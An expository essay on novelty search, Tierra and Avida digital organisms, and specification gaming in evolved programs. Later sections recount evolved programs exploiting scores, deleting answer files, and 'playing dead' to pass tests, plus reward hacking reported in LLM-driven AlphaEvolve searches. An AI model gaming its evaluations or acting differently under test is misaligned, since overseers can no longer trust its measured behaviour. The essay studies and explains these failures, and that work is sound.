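When Lehman and Stanley removed the two outer walls, a robot could end up somewhere new by wandering through the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, down from 39 of 40, and was not significantly better than the objective-based search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and adds a human user to guide it.

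Using many measurements to describe a robot's behavior is less of a problem. Recording the robot's position 200 times during its trip gives a space of 400 dimensions, yet novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. The walls still limited what a robot could do, and small networks could produce only fairly simple paths. Novelty search has trouble when there are endless easy ways to be different that have nothing to do with the task.

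Novelty search can also fail in enclosed mazes. For their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each, evolving small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved the most, but every method did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 squares. Novelty search also doesn't keep finding new things indefinitely. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, even evolutionary algorithms built for divergence soon run out of new things to find.

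### The myth of the objective

Stanley and Lehman turned these results into an argument about human achievement in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book for general readers. They write that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble it, so people who measure their progress by resemblance will miss the steps they need. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but nobody developed vacuum tubes in order to compute. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting "stepping stones", discoveries that are interesting in themselves and may lead somewhere, and they apply the idea to schools and the funding of science. In slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Stanley lists such lessons and adds that "these implications are not about computer science".

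The experiments establish a narrower point about misleading measures of progress. On the hard maze, making the finish the objective made reaching it less likely, but the objective was measured as straight-line distance. A score based on distance along the corridors would not have led the search into dead ends. Stanley and Lehman can fairly reply that writing such a score requires knowing the route, which nobody does for a really ambitious goal. Still, a person can have a goal without using closeness to it to measure progress.

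The evidence nearest to the book's claim comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, often starting from pictures that others had published. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again with the same software, but scored candidates by their likeness to the chosen picture. In 20 attempts at each picture, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt, they reproduced the simplest pattern 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once. They never reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull, although visitors had originally reached the skull in 74 generations. The skull's ancestors had looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and selection for likeness to a skull would have rejected them.

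This is good evidence that resemblance to the end result can be a poor guide to the steps before it. It doesn't show that the skull was more likely to appear when nobody was aiming for it. Visitors found it once, and Woolley and Stanley say that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They chose the skull as a target after it had already been found. They anticipate this objection and reply that an evolutionary system should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them. That may be right, but it changes the question from whether objectives prevent a given achievement to whether we should ask for a given achievement at all.

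The book's other evidence is mostly stories of unplanned success, with no count of unplanned failures for comparison. The book also exempts modest objectives, those "only a stepping stone away", which makes its thesis hard to refute because any planned success can be called modest afterwards. The mathematician Reuben Hersh nevertheless took the experiments to demonstrate the general claim. In the abstract of his review, *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses! or Book Review* (2015), he writes that they show a difficult goal is best approached by rewarding novelty. Lehman and Stanley had warned readers in *Abandoning Objectives* not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search.

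Natural evolution is their other main example of a search with no final objective. They argue that reproduction can't be its objective, since large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than bacteria. This is the wrong comparison, because whales compete with other whales, not bacteria. Their conclusion that nature aims at no particular organism doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Quality-diversity and open-ended search

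Because novelty search doesn't refine what it finds, researchers soon combined it with selection for performance. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, selecting for novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but selecting for both novelty and fitness gave more exact solutions.

Quality-diversity algorithms compare a candidate's performance only with that of others that behave similarly. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The experimenter divides the space of behaviours into cells, and the computer keeps the best candidate found so far in each. If the cells separate hopping gaits from walking gaits and the score is speed, a slow hopper survives until a faster hopper appears, even if every walker is faster than both. The run ends with a varied collection of good robots instead of one winner. The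 designer's goal again affects which candidates are copied, but only through comparisons within a cell.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves a population of language models, produced by merging existing ones, alongside the tasks that test them. It presents this as a first step towards finding new language models by "more open-ended search", and describes novelty search as working without relying directly on predefined objectives. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a system with no optimisation metric, in which novelty would be a by-product of blind variation and competition between evolving programs. The system's designers still have a goal, which is to cultivate machine intelligence.

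Lehman and Stanley called a search open-ended if it keeps producing new forms, whereas others in artificial life also require the new forms to be adaptive. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) uses "open-ended search" to mean a search in which the range of candidates is open-ended but the objectives are explicit. Its system combines a language model with a second model that learns from past tests to estimate how well new candidates will score, and the paper applies it to designing antibodies and molecules and to training neural networks. A reader who knows the phrase from novelty search could easily assume that the system has no objectives.

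Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, revisited Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of human visitors. The models evolved new pictures, but these differed clearly from the ones people had made with the same kind of system. Picbreeder as a whole never had an objective, but its visitors' tastes seem to have partly shaped what it produced.

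## Tierra and Avida, where programs compete to copy themselves

Tierra's programs contain the instructions for copying themselves, and nobody scores them, whereas in novelty search the computer does the copying, based on a score that the experimenters wrote. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra, called its programs creatures. Researchers now usually use the term digital organisms for computer programs that copy themselves, with errors, and compete for memory or processor time.

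### How Tierra works

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes a shared block of computer memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor. It can write only to its own stretch and to one it has reserved for an offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". It copies itself as follows.

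1. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for markers, which are short patterns of instructions that do nothing.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
4. It runs a copying routine, which transfers its instructions to the new block one at a time.
5. It divides. The copy gets its own processor, and the parent goes back to step 3.

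Two parts of the system software manage the population. The slicer gives each program a short turn on the real processor, and the reaper starts removing programs when the soup is about 80 per cent full. New programs join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and the reaper removes the program at the top. A program can move up a place when one of its instructions fails, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty programs first. The software also flips bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and more often during copying.

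### Parasites and resistant hosts

The ancestor's descendants filled the soup after about 400,000 instructions. Much shorter programs usually appeared within the first few million. Ray traced one kind to a single flipped bit in the marker for the copying routine, which turned it into the marker for the program's end. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and produces an offspring of 45 instructions, without the copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the system searches the surrounding soup for the right marker, typically up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an 80-instruction program lies within range, the short program copies itself by running that program's routine.

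Ray called the short programs parasites, and they depend on their hosts to copy themselves. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copying routine. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die off until the hosts recover. Unlike a tapeworm, though, a parasite in Tierra takes nothing from its host. It runs the host's code on its own processor time, so the host suffers only from the extra competition. Ray calls these parasites "commensal", the biological term for an organism that benefits from another without harming it. In one experiment the parasite also preserved variety. A community that began with 20 sizes of host had eight left after 30 million instructions. When Ray added the parasite and ran the same community for 35 million instructions, 15 sizes of host remained.

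Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, but beside the ancestor it survived indefinitely. He calls this immunity, though he doesn't explain how it works. Calling it a defence also implies that the trait spread because it kept parasites out. There is some evidence for that. Without parasites, a 79-instruction program did no better than one of 80. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. If they dominated because they were resistant, then defence is the selected-effect function of their resistance.

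Other programs, the hyper-parasites, do take processor time from parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite. The routine loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Ray writes that the parasite had called the routine "with the expectation that control will return". In literal terms, the parasite's remaining instructions work only if control returns. The metaphor is useful because it draws attention to the condition that the hyper-parasite breaks, and any programmer can translate it.

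### What Ray decided in advance

Ray writes that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". In literal terms, a program's reproductive fitness depends on its neighbours, and nobody wrote a rule that sets it. The 45-instruction program, for example, reproduces quickly among ancestors but does not reproduce alone.

Ray still designed Tierra with a goal. He wanted it to produce increasing diversity and complexity, like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Nearly every mutation breaks a program written in ordinary machine code, so he devised a language with only 32 instructions. He also had programs locate code by its pattern instead of its numerical address, which is how a parasite finds a host's copying routine. He told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had fixed nothing in advance except the programs' "physics and chemistry"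 and the design of the computer, but those are large exceptions. The reaper's rule comes close to a score, since Ray chose to make programs die sooner if they make errors.

He also chose how selection treats size. The number of instructions that a program may execute in each turn is proportional to

(length)ᵖ,

where the experimenter sets *p*. Suppose that a program's copying time is proportional to its length. If *p* is 0, an 80-instruction program needs twice as many turns to copy itself as a 40-instruction one, so selection favours short programs. If *p* is 1, the longer program's turns are twice as long and the difference disappears. If *p* is 2, it needs only half as many turns as the shorter one. Small parasites proliferated when the setting favoured small size, and in one run that favoured large size, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions. To say that evolution in Tierra "discovered"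 the advantage of being short is therefore partly to describe a number that Ray typed in.

Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, puts the "natural" in Tierra's natural selection in quotation marks because the selection depends on an environment that the user specifies. He suggests "internal" and "external" selection as more accurate terms. That seems right. Ray's preferences affected the conditions under which programs reproduced, but he didn't specify which traits he wanted, and he didn't ask for a parasite of 45 instructions. Channon and Damper (2000) go further in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, arguing that artificial selection, their name for Packard's extrinsic adaptation, can select only for what someone has specified, so any new kind of behaviour must come from interactions within the system.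 They concede that artificial selection can produce solutions that the experimenter didn't anticipate.

### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida, a later platform for digital organisms, again uses a written list of rewards. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they live on a grid of cells, where each offspring replaces its parent or one of the parent's neighbours. The software also gives a program extra processor time if it performs a rewarded logic function on 32-digit binary numbers and its output is exactly right.

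The hardest of the nine rewarded functions is EQU, short for "equals". Its output has a 1 wherever two input numbers have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, which returns 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU takes at least five nands. Performing a function that takes at least *n* nands multiplies the program's speed by 2ⁿ, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU. A program is rewarded for each function only once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none.

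In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function can evolve. Each population started from 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but performed no logic function.

| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
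| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The 360 populations covered every way of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each. At least one population in each group of ten evolved EQU, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. The EQU-only populations went through more different programs than the fully rewarded ones, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, so they did not fail for lack of variety.

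Lenski and colleagues reconstructed one line of descent completely. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change from the ancestor. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it, two of them by more than half. One of those two destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, a simpler rewarded function, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the experimenters reversed the harmful mutation in the program that had just gained EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 successful populations, the change just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

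They expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on which EQU could build. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since Darwin held that complex organs develop through simpler stages that were useful in themselves. They add that EQU never evolved without such rewards. The reply succeeds as a defence of the test, but it leaves open how often natural environments offer such a series of useful stages. The set-up also differs from Weasel, because the computer rewards NAND in its own right and never compares a program with one that performs EQU.

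### Whether EQU was the goal

The designers did have EQU as a goal, in a qualified sense. They chose it as the function to study and gave it the largest reward, but they wanted to learn when a program that performs EQU would evolve, not to use the program. They predicted that EQU would evolve much less often if no other function were rewarded, and the 50 runs that failed to evolve it supported their hypothesis.

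The process did not aim at EQU. Only two individuals ever carried the program that had lost NAND, and one of them happened to have an offspring with the right further mutation, so the loss was not a sacrifice for a later gain. Aiming at EQU would also give no reason to expect the 50 failures when only EQU was rewarded. A defender of goal-directed language could say that selection was pursuing whatever made programs reproduce faster at the time. That fits the results better, but it means EQU was not the goal.

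Performing EQU came to have a function in the organisms, but it did not become their goal. The first program to perform it in any population did so through a new mutation, so past selection for EQU could not explain why the ability was there. In the line that the experimenters reconstructed, that program needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. EQU persisted among its descendants because it had gained their ancestors processor time, so performing EQU became a selected-effect function of those instructions. It would still fail the test of goal-directedness that Dickinson used with the rats, because a program would go on running the same instructions if a researcher stopped rewarding EQU. The population might lose EQU, but only through selection and mutation over many generations.

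### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues, including Ofria and Lenski, found that selection may not favour the fastest replicator at high mutation rates, although people often say that it does. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral digital organisms, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. When they made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough.

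Caltech's account of the work explains this with the image of a fitness landscape. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations are a long way down, and the slow one on a lower but flatter peak. Suppose that a fast program makes 1.5 copies while a slow one makes 1, and that a mutation is fatal at any of 40 places in the fast program but at only 10 in the slow one. If each place mutates with probability *u*, the numbers of working copies are

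fast: 1.5 × (1 − *u*)⁴⁰

slow: (1 − *u*)¹⁰.

At a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent, these come to 1.23 and 0.95, so the fast program wins. At 2 per cent they come to 0.67 and 0.82, so the slow one wins. The two values are equal at about 1.3 per cent.

Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that at high mutation rates a population can raise its average fitness even as its individuals copy themselves more slowly. "Selection favours the fastest replicator" therefore holds if the replicator is a whole cloud of related mutants and its speed is the cloud's average, but not if it means the speed at which a single program copies itself. An existing mathematical theory of mutant clouds had predicted this result without referring to goals. Someone who reasons about what a program "wants" can also predict it correctly by supposing that the program wants working descendants and not merely copies. But at low mutation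 rates, assuming either goal leads to the same prediction, so a person could use the wrong one for years without noticing.

### Instances of evolution or simulations of it

Ray intended "to synthesize rather than simulate life". Lenski and colleagues make a narrower claim, about evolution, and quote Dennett's view that it will occur wherever there is replication, variation and competition. Avida has all three, and its programs actually copy themselves and compete rather than simulating these processes. When a program copies itself, there are two programs, and they compete for the same processor.

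The philosopher Robert Pennock, one of Lenski's co-authors, defends a version of this in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007). He argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of the thing simulated and omits another, and that what counts as relevant depends on the purpose. Tierra and Avida therefore simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. *Introduction to digital evolution*, from an online encyclopedia of artificial life, compares digital evolution to evolution in plants, which nobody would call a simulation of evolution in animals.

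The philosopher Philippe Huneman disagrees about what biologists can learn from such systems. He argues that simulations can provide only candidate explanations for patterns in nature. A simulated process may have the same form as a natural one, but in nature it is always mixed with many others. On this view, the EQU experiment shows that harmful mutations can be steps towards a complex function, but biologists would need separate evidence that they were steps towards any particular organ.

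These positions are largely compatible. A population in Avida can be a real case of natural selection and still be a poor guide to how beetles evolve, just as beetles may be a poor guide to how bacteria evolve. Pennock's point matters more for functions, because selected-effect functions require a history of selection. If selection in Avida is real, its programs have functions as literally as hearts do. It doesn't follow that the programs are alive, although The New Atlantis reports that Pennock finds it increasingly difficult to doubt that they are.

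### Self-copying programs without an ancestor

Ray and the designers of Avida wrote their ancestral programs by hand, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. Their soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language called BFF in which a program can rewrite itself and its neighbour. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result and separates the halves again. This procedure does not itself score or copy programs. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copy themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often without random mutation.

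The choice of language strongly affects whether self-copiers arise. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier that the researchers could write by hand in it is 60 bytes long, and they suspect that such programs are too long to arise by chance. When they added a hand-written one to the soup, its copies often took over.

They concluded from the BFF runs that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, tested whether this interaction is especially good at producing self-copiers. The earlier work had recognised self-copiers by their takeover of the soup, but the follow-up used a detector that can identify a single one, so the researchers could compare BFF with programs drawn at random.

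| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a self-copier appeared |
|---|---|
| BFF, with programs run in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF tends to write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

With the right mixture of bytes, blind sampling found self-copiers about 50 times as fast as BFF did. The mixture's designers added 64 because it helps a program start copying exactly one program-length away. By Dembski and Marks's measure, moving from equal proportions to this mixture is worth about 8 bits. The mixture still outperformed BFF when Knierim and colleagues limited random change to a rate similar to BFF's. Interaction is necessary because a self-copier cannot spread without it. The earlier emphasis on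 interaction seems to come more from the method of detection than from any talk of goals, because a method that registers only takeovers will miss self-copiers that never spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in the language Lisp.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to a soup of this kind. They filled it with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave each of 32 groups a polynomial to calculate. A program that answers correctly is more likely to meet a partner, but it spreads only if it can also copy itself. Both abilities evolved. The earliest successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of tasks solved fell as they spread. Programs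 that needed only a few bytes for copying, and so had room for arithmetic, later replaced them. This replacement also happened without tasks, though more slowly. Cicala and colleagues attribute it to the compact programs' greater robustness to mutation, which was also the slow copiers' advantage in Wilke's experiment.

Cicala and colleagues also made a successful program less likely to meet a partner the more steps it took in the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early when tested but not when paired, much as some Avida organisms reportedly "played dead" under test. The researchers say that these programs "distinguish" the two situations, which is true in the sense that the programs respond to a difference between them. During a test, one part of the processor's memory holds the input, which is almost never zero, whereas in a pairing it starts at zero. The programs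 stop if the number there isn't zero, so a researcher who put a 5 there before a pairing could make such a program stop before it had copied itself.

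## Evolved creatures and programs said to cheat

Researchers in these fields were already telling stories about programs that behave differently under test when the Z80 soup produced its examples. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected such stories from the researchers involved. They wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. Because they asked for surprises, the collection cannot show how common surprises are, and they suggest a survey to find out. The collection is better evidence of how researchers talk. Lehman and colleagues write of evolution "outsmarting" the people who study it, and in their last sentence they tell readers to expect it to "surprise, delight, and even outwit us".

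### What the computer measured

The words in the last column are those of Lehman and colleagues.

| Experiment | What the researchers wanted | What the computer measured | What evolved | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, walking | Creatures that cross the ground with limbs or like snakes | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault | They "fall strategically" |
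| Krcah, jumping | Creatures that jump high | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Mostly jumpers, but also motionless towers | A "loophole" |
| Krcah, corrected test | The same | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A heavy "head" on a long pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air | "Another cheat" |
| GenProg, sorting | A repaired sorting program | Tests passed, each checking that the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | It "found an easier solution" |
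| Ofria, Avida | A population whose copying could not speed up | Each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment | Programs that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs | "Playing dead" |

Karl Sims built his creatures from connected blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints, and evolved bodies and networks together. When he selected for speed, tall towers did well by falling over. If a rigid, uniform tower 10 metres high falls flat without slipping, its centre of mass lands 5 metres to one side. Over a ten-second trial that is an average of half a metre per second, faster than a clumsy early walker can move, and a tower twice as high scores twice as much. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before the computer began to measure its speed.

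Peter Krcah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall, static towers that scored well without moving. To rule out the towers, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures then scored almost ten times as well. When he watched them move, he saw that they were tall poles that fell headfirst and swung their lower ends into the air without jumping.

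Lehman and colleagues connect such cases with two laws about human institutions. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people base decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt both the number and the activity it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

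Campbell and Goodhart were writing about people, who can understand a measure and get around it on purpose. Sims's towers show that the effect doesn't require understanding. Speed is a good sign of walking among the creatures a designer has in mind, but the computer also copies fast creatures that the designer never imagined.

### Whose rule the creatures broke

A person who cheats breaks a rule that they know or ought to know. Sims's creatures broke the rule that they should get their speed from walking or crawling, which Sims had in mind but did not build into the test until later.

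The same collection includes a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Antoine Cully and colleagues had used MAP-Elites to find the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They thought that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm produced one that flipped onto its back and walked with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues list this robot among the "legitimate solutions" and the falling towers among the results of badly specified fitness functions. In both cases selection favoured an unforeseen way of scoring well, but only Cully's team was happy with the result. "Cheat" and "legitimate" therefore describe how a result relates to the designer's goal, and they would apply even if the robots had no goals.

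Talk of cheating can also shift blame from the fitness function to the algorithm. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they supplied a model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The best-scoring arrangement put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model did not account for that case. The physicists corrected the model, but the next run violated a different law, and they ended the collaboration. The anecdote doesn't show whether they would have stayed if they had described the problem differently, but Punch's team described it more accurately, since the algorithm had no information about physics except the model's scores.

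### Two of the stories in plain terms

Krcah's second test can be described without verbs of intention. The computer scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and a kick from the foot of the pole toppled them head first. This raised the foot far above the ground, so these creatures received high scores and the computer copied them.

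GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and copies programs more often the more tests they pass. The tests for one sorting program accepted any output in which no number was out of order. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed, and GenProg copied it.

These versions make the mistakes easy to find. Krcah's score was the same whether a foot left the ground in a jump or swung up in a fall. The sorting tests did not require the output to contain the numbers in the input. In other cases the fault is in the simulator. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, and errors in the simulator's approximate arithmetic added up and pushed them through the water. A programmer who reads that evolution found a new way "to cheat" at swimming still has to work out that the arithmetic needs fixing.

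But the plain versions are less help in predicting what will go wrong next. Suppose the testers also require the output to have the right length. Someone who asks how a lazy cheat would pass will soon think of a list of zeros, which is in order and can be any length. The plain description of the empty list doesn't suggest this, although a careful reader could find it by listing every output the tests accept. Lehman and colleagues recommend this way of thinking when they advise researchers to adopt "an adversarial mindset" towards their own designs. Here the goal description passes the first part of the test for such descriptions, because it helps a competent person predict something they would probably overlook without it.

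Describing an evolved program as cheating can lead to false predictions. In another GenProg experiment, the computer scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which it kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when it had nothing to compare them with. Someone who thought the program was cheating to win would expect it to gain an advantage over its rivals, but the programs tested after the deletion got the same perfect score.

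In principle, someone could predict which loophole will turn up without imagining a cheat, by counting the high-scoring designs of each kind. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than doing what the experimenter wants. Evolution does not look for the simple option, but mutation is more likely to produce the kinds of design that are more numerous. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether the robots would steer gently towards it, as in a well-known hand-made design, but many spun their way there. They found that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, whereas gentle steering requires a delicate balance. Usually nobody can count the designs in advance, so it is still useful to imagine what a cheat would do.

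### Playing dead

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand mutations, but some were also evolving to copy themselves faster, which complicated the study. After every mutation, the Avida software paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated environment, and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

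Selection explains this without assuming any deception. A mutation that sped up copying normally got its carrier removed unless the carrier also halted in the test. Lineages that halted could therefore keep these mutations, and they outgrew the rest. Halting thus acquired the selected-effect function of getting fast copiers past the test. This can be meant literally, as it is when biologists say that a harmless fly's stripes are for deceiving birds.

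To intend to deceive, the program would also have to represent the test as a test, or represent what the tester would conclude, and halt because of that representation. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that it had such a representation. As with the Z80 programs, a researcher could check by supplying the test's inputs outside the test. A program trying to fool the tester should keep copying, provided it could tell that the test was over.

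Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, so that a program could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that earned them extra speed. A program that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test without showing its advantage, and it can use the advantage later. Such a program behaves the same way in both environments, which also counts against the idea that the programs were detecting a test. Anyone who held that idea would have expected the random inputs to end the problem. A prediction that evolution would find another way round would have been right, although it would have attributed a goal to the process. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and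 removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

Retellings of the story have come to credit the organisms with more understanding. Lehman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the organisms had evolved "to recognize those inputs", which fairly describes a response. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that shares two of the original's lead authors, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that "their understanding of the test was expressed solely through strategic behavioral changes". They compare the organisms with Claude 3 Opus, a language model. Anthropic had asked it to find a sentence about pizza in a pile of unrelated documents. Its answer included the sentence and a remark that someone might have put it there to see whether the model was paying attention.

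That comment mentions a test and a reason for it. The organisms' halting is no evidence that they had either idea, so it isn't a wordless version of the same understanding. Here the vocabulary does seem to have led careful writers to claim more than their evidence supports. Their practical warning still holds, because a system that behaves differently under test makes the test unreliable whether or not the system understands anything.

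### Wishful names and the claim of creativity

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized what he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers were giving procedures names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, after what they hoped the procedures would do. McDermott objected that programmers who use such names assume what they have to show, and are likely to be the first people misled. He suggested calling a procedure like UNDERSTAND G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. He also proposed renaming the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

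His warning applies most directly to fitness functions. If a researcher calls a score "jump height", a tenfold rise looks like a tenfold better jump. If the score is called "greatest height of the block that started lowest", the same rise would prompt the researcher to ask how the block got there. McDermott's remedy also works for evolved behaviour. "Halts on input pattern A" would have been a duller name than "playing dead", but hardly anyone would then have credited the organisms with understanding. "Cheat" is slightly different because it expresses a researcher's disappointment rather than hope.

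"Creativity" is closer to what McDermott had in mind, because Lehman and colleagues want to persuade biologists that digital evolution is more than "only a simulation". They adopt what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness, and they say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. They argue that it would be parochial to withhold the word from a process whose products we would call creative if people had made them.

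This is consistent, since the definition concerns the product and not how anyone arrived at it. It leaves open what the product has to be effective at. Krcah's pole scored well but was useless for jumping, so it counts as creative only if effectiveness is judged by the score. The definition also does not support the other words in the collection. "Outwit" implies that one side anticipated the other, but evolution did not anticipate Krcah's correction and produced poles because Krcah had started to reward them.

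One anecdote goes further and describes evolution as having its own "agenda". It concerns bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to accumulate code that does nothing. Suppose two programs earn the same score with ten working instructions each, but one also carries 10 idle instructions and the other 90. A single random change hits working code half the time in the shorter program and a tenth of the time in the longer one. The longer program therefore leaves more offspring that still work, and programs grow until the computer runs extremely slowly. The "agenda" is the difference between the fitness function, which ignores idle code, and reproductive fitness, which in this case rewards it.

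In the same anecdote, researchers expected better results if they let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate. Instead, the rate fell to zero, because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and adaptation stopped. Anyone who thinks of evolution as seeking the best organisms might well expect it to keep a useful supply of mutations. Goal language may plausibly have misled the researchers in this way, but Lehman and colleagues do not say where the expectation came from. Their own statement that evolution "short-sightedly" turned mutation off at least points the reader towards the right explanation.

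### When a language model writes the variations

In all these cases, mutation did not depend on the score. That is no longer true of many evolutionary systems, in which a language model writes the changes. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify the better ones, scores the results and repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the changes as intelligent modifications that draw on the logic of the parent programs and on the user's advice, "not random character flips". Dharna and colleagues call such edits "goal-directed".

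People who run these systems often report exploited scores. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without making useful progress towards the goal, "a frequent failure pattern". In one case a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. One mathematician said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search through about 2,500 designs for detectors that read a language model's internal activity, and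 reports "(unintentional) reward hacking".

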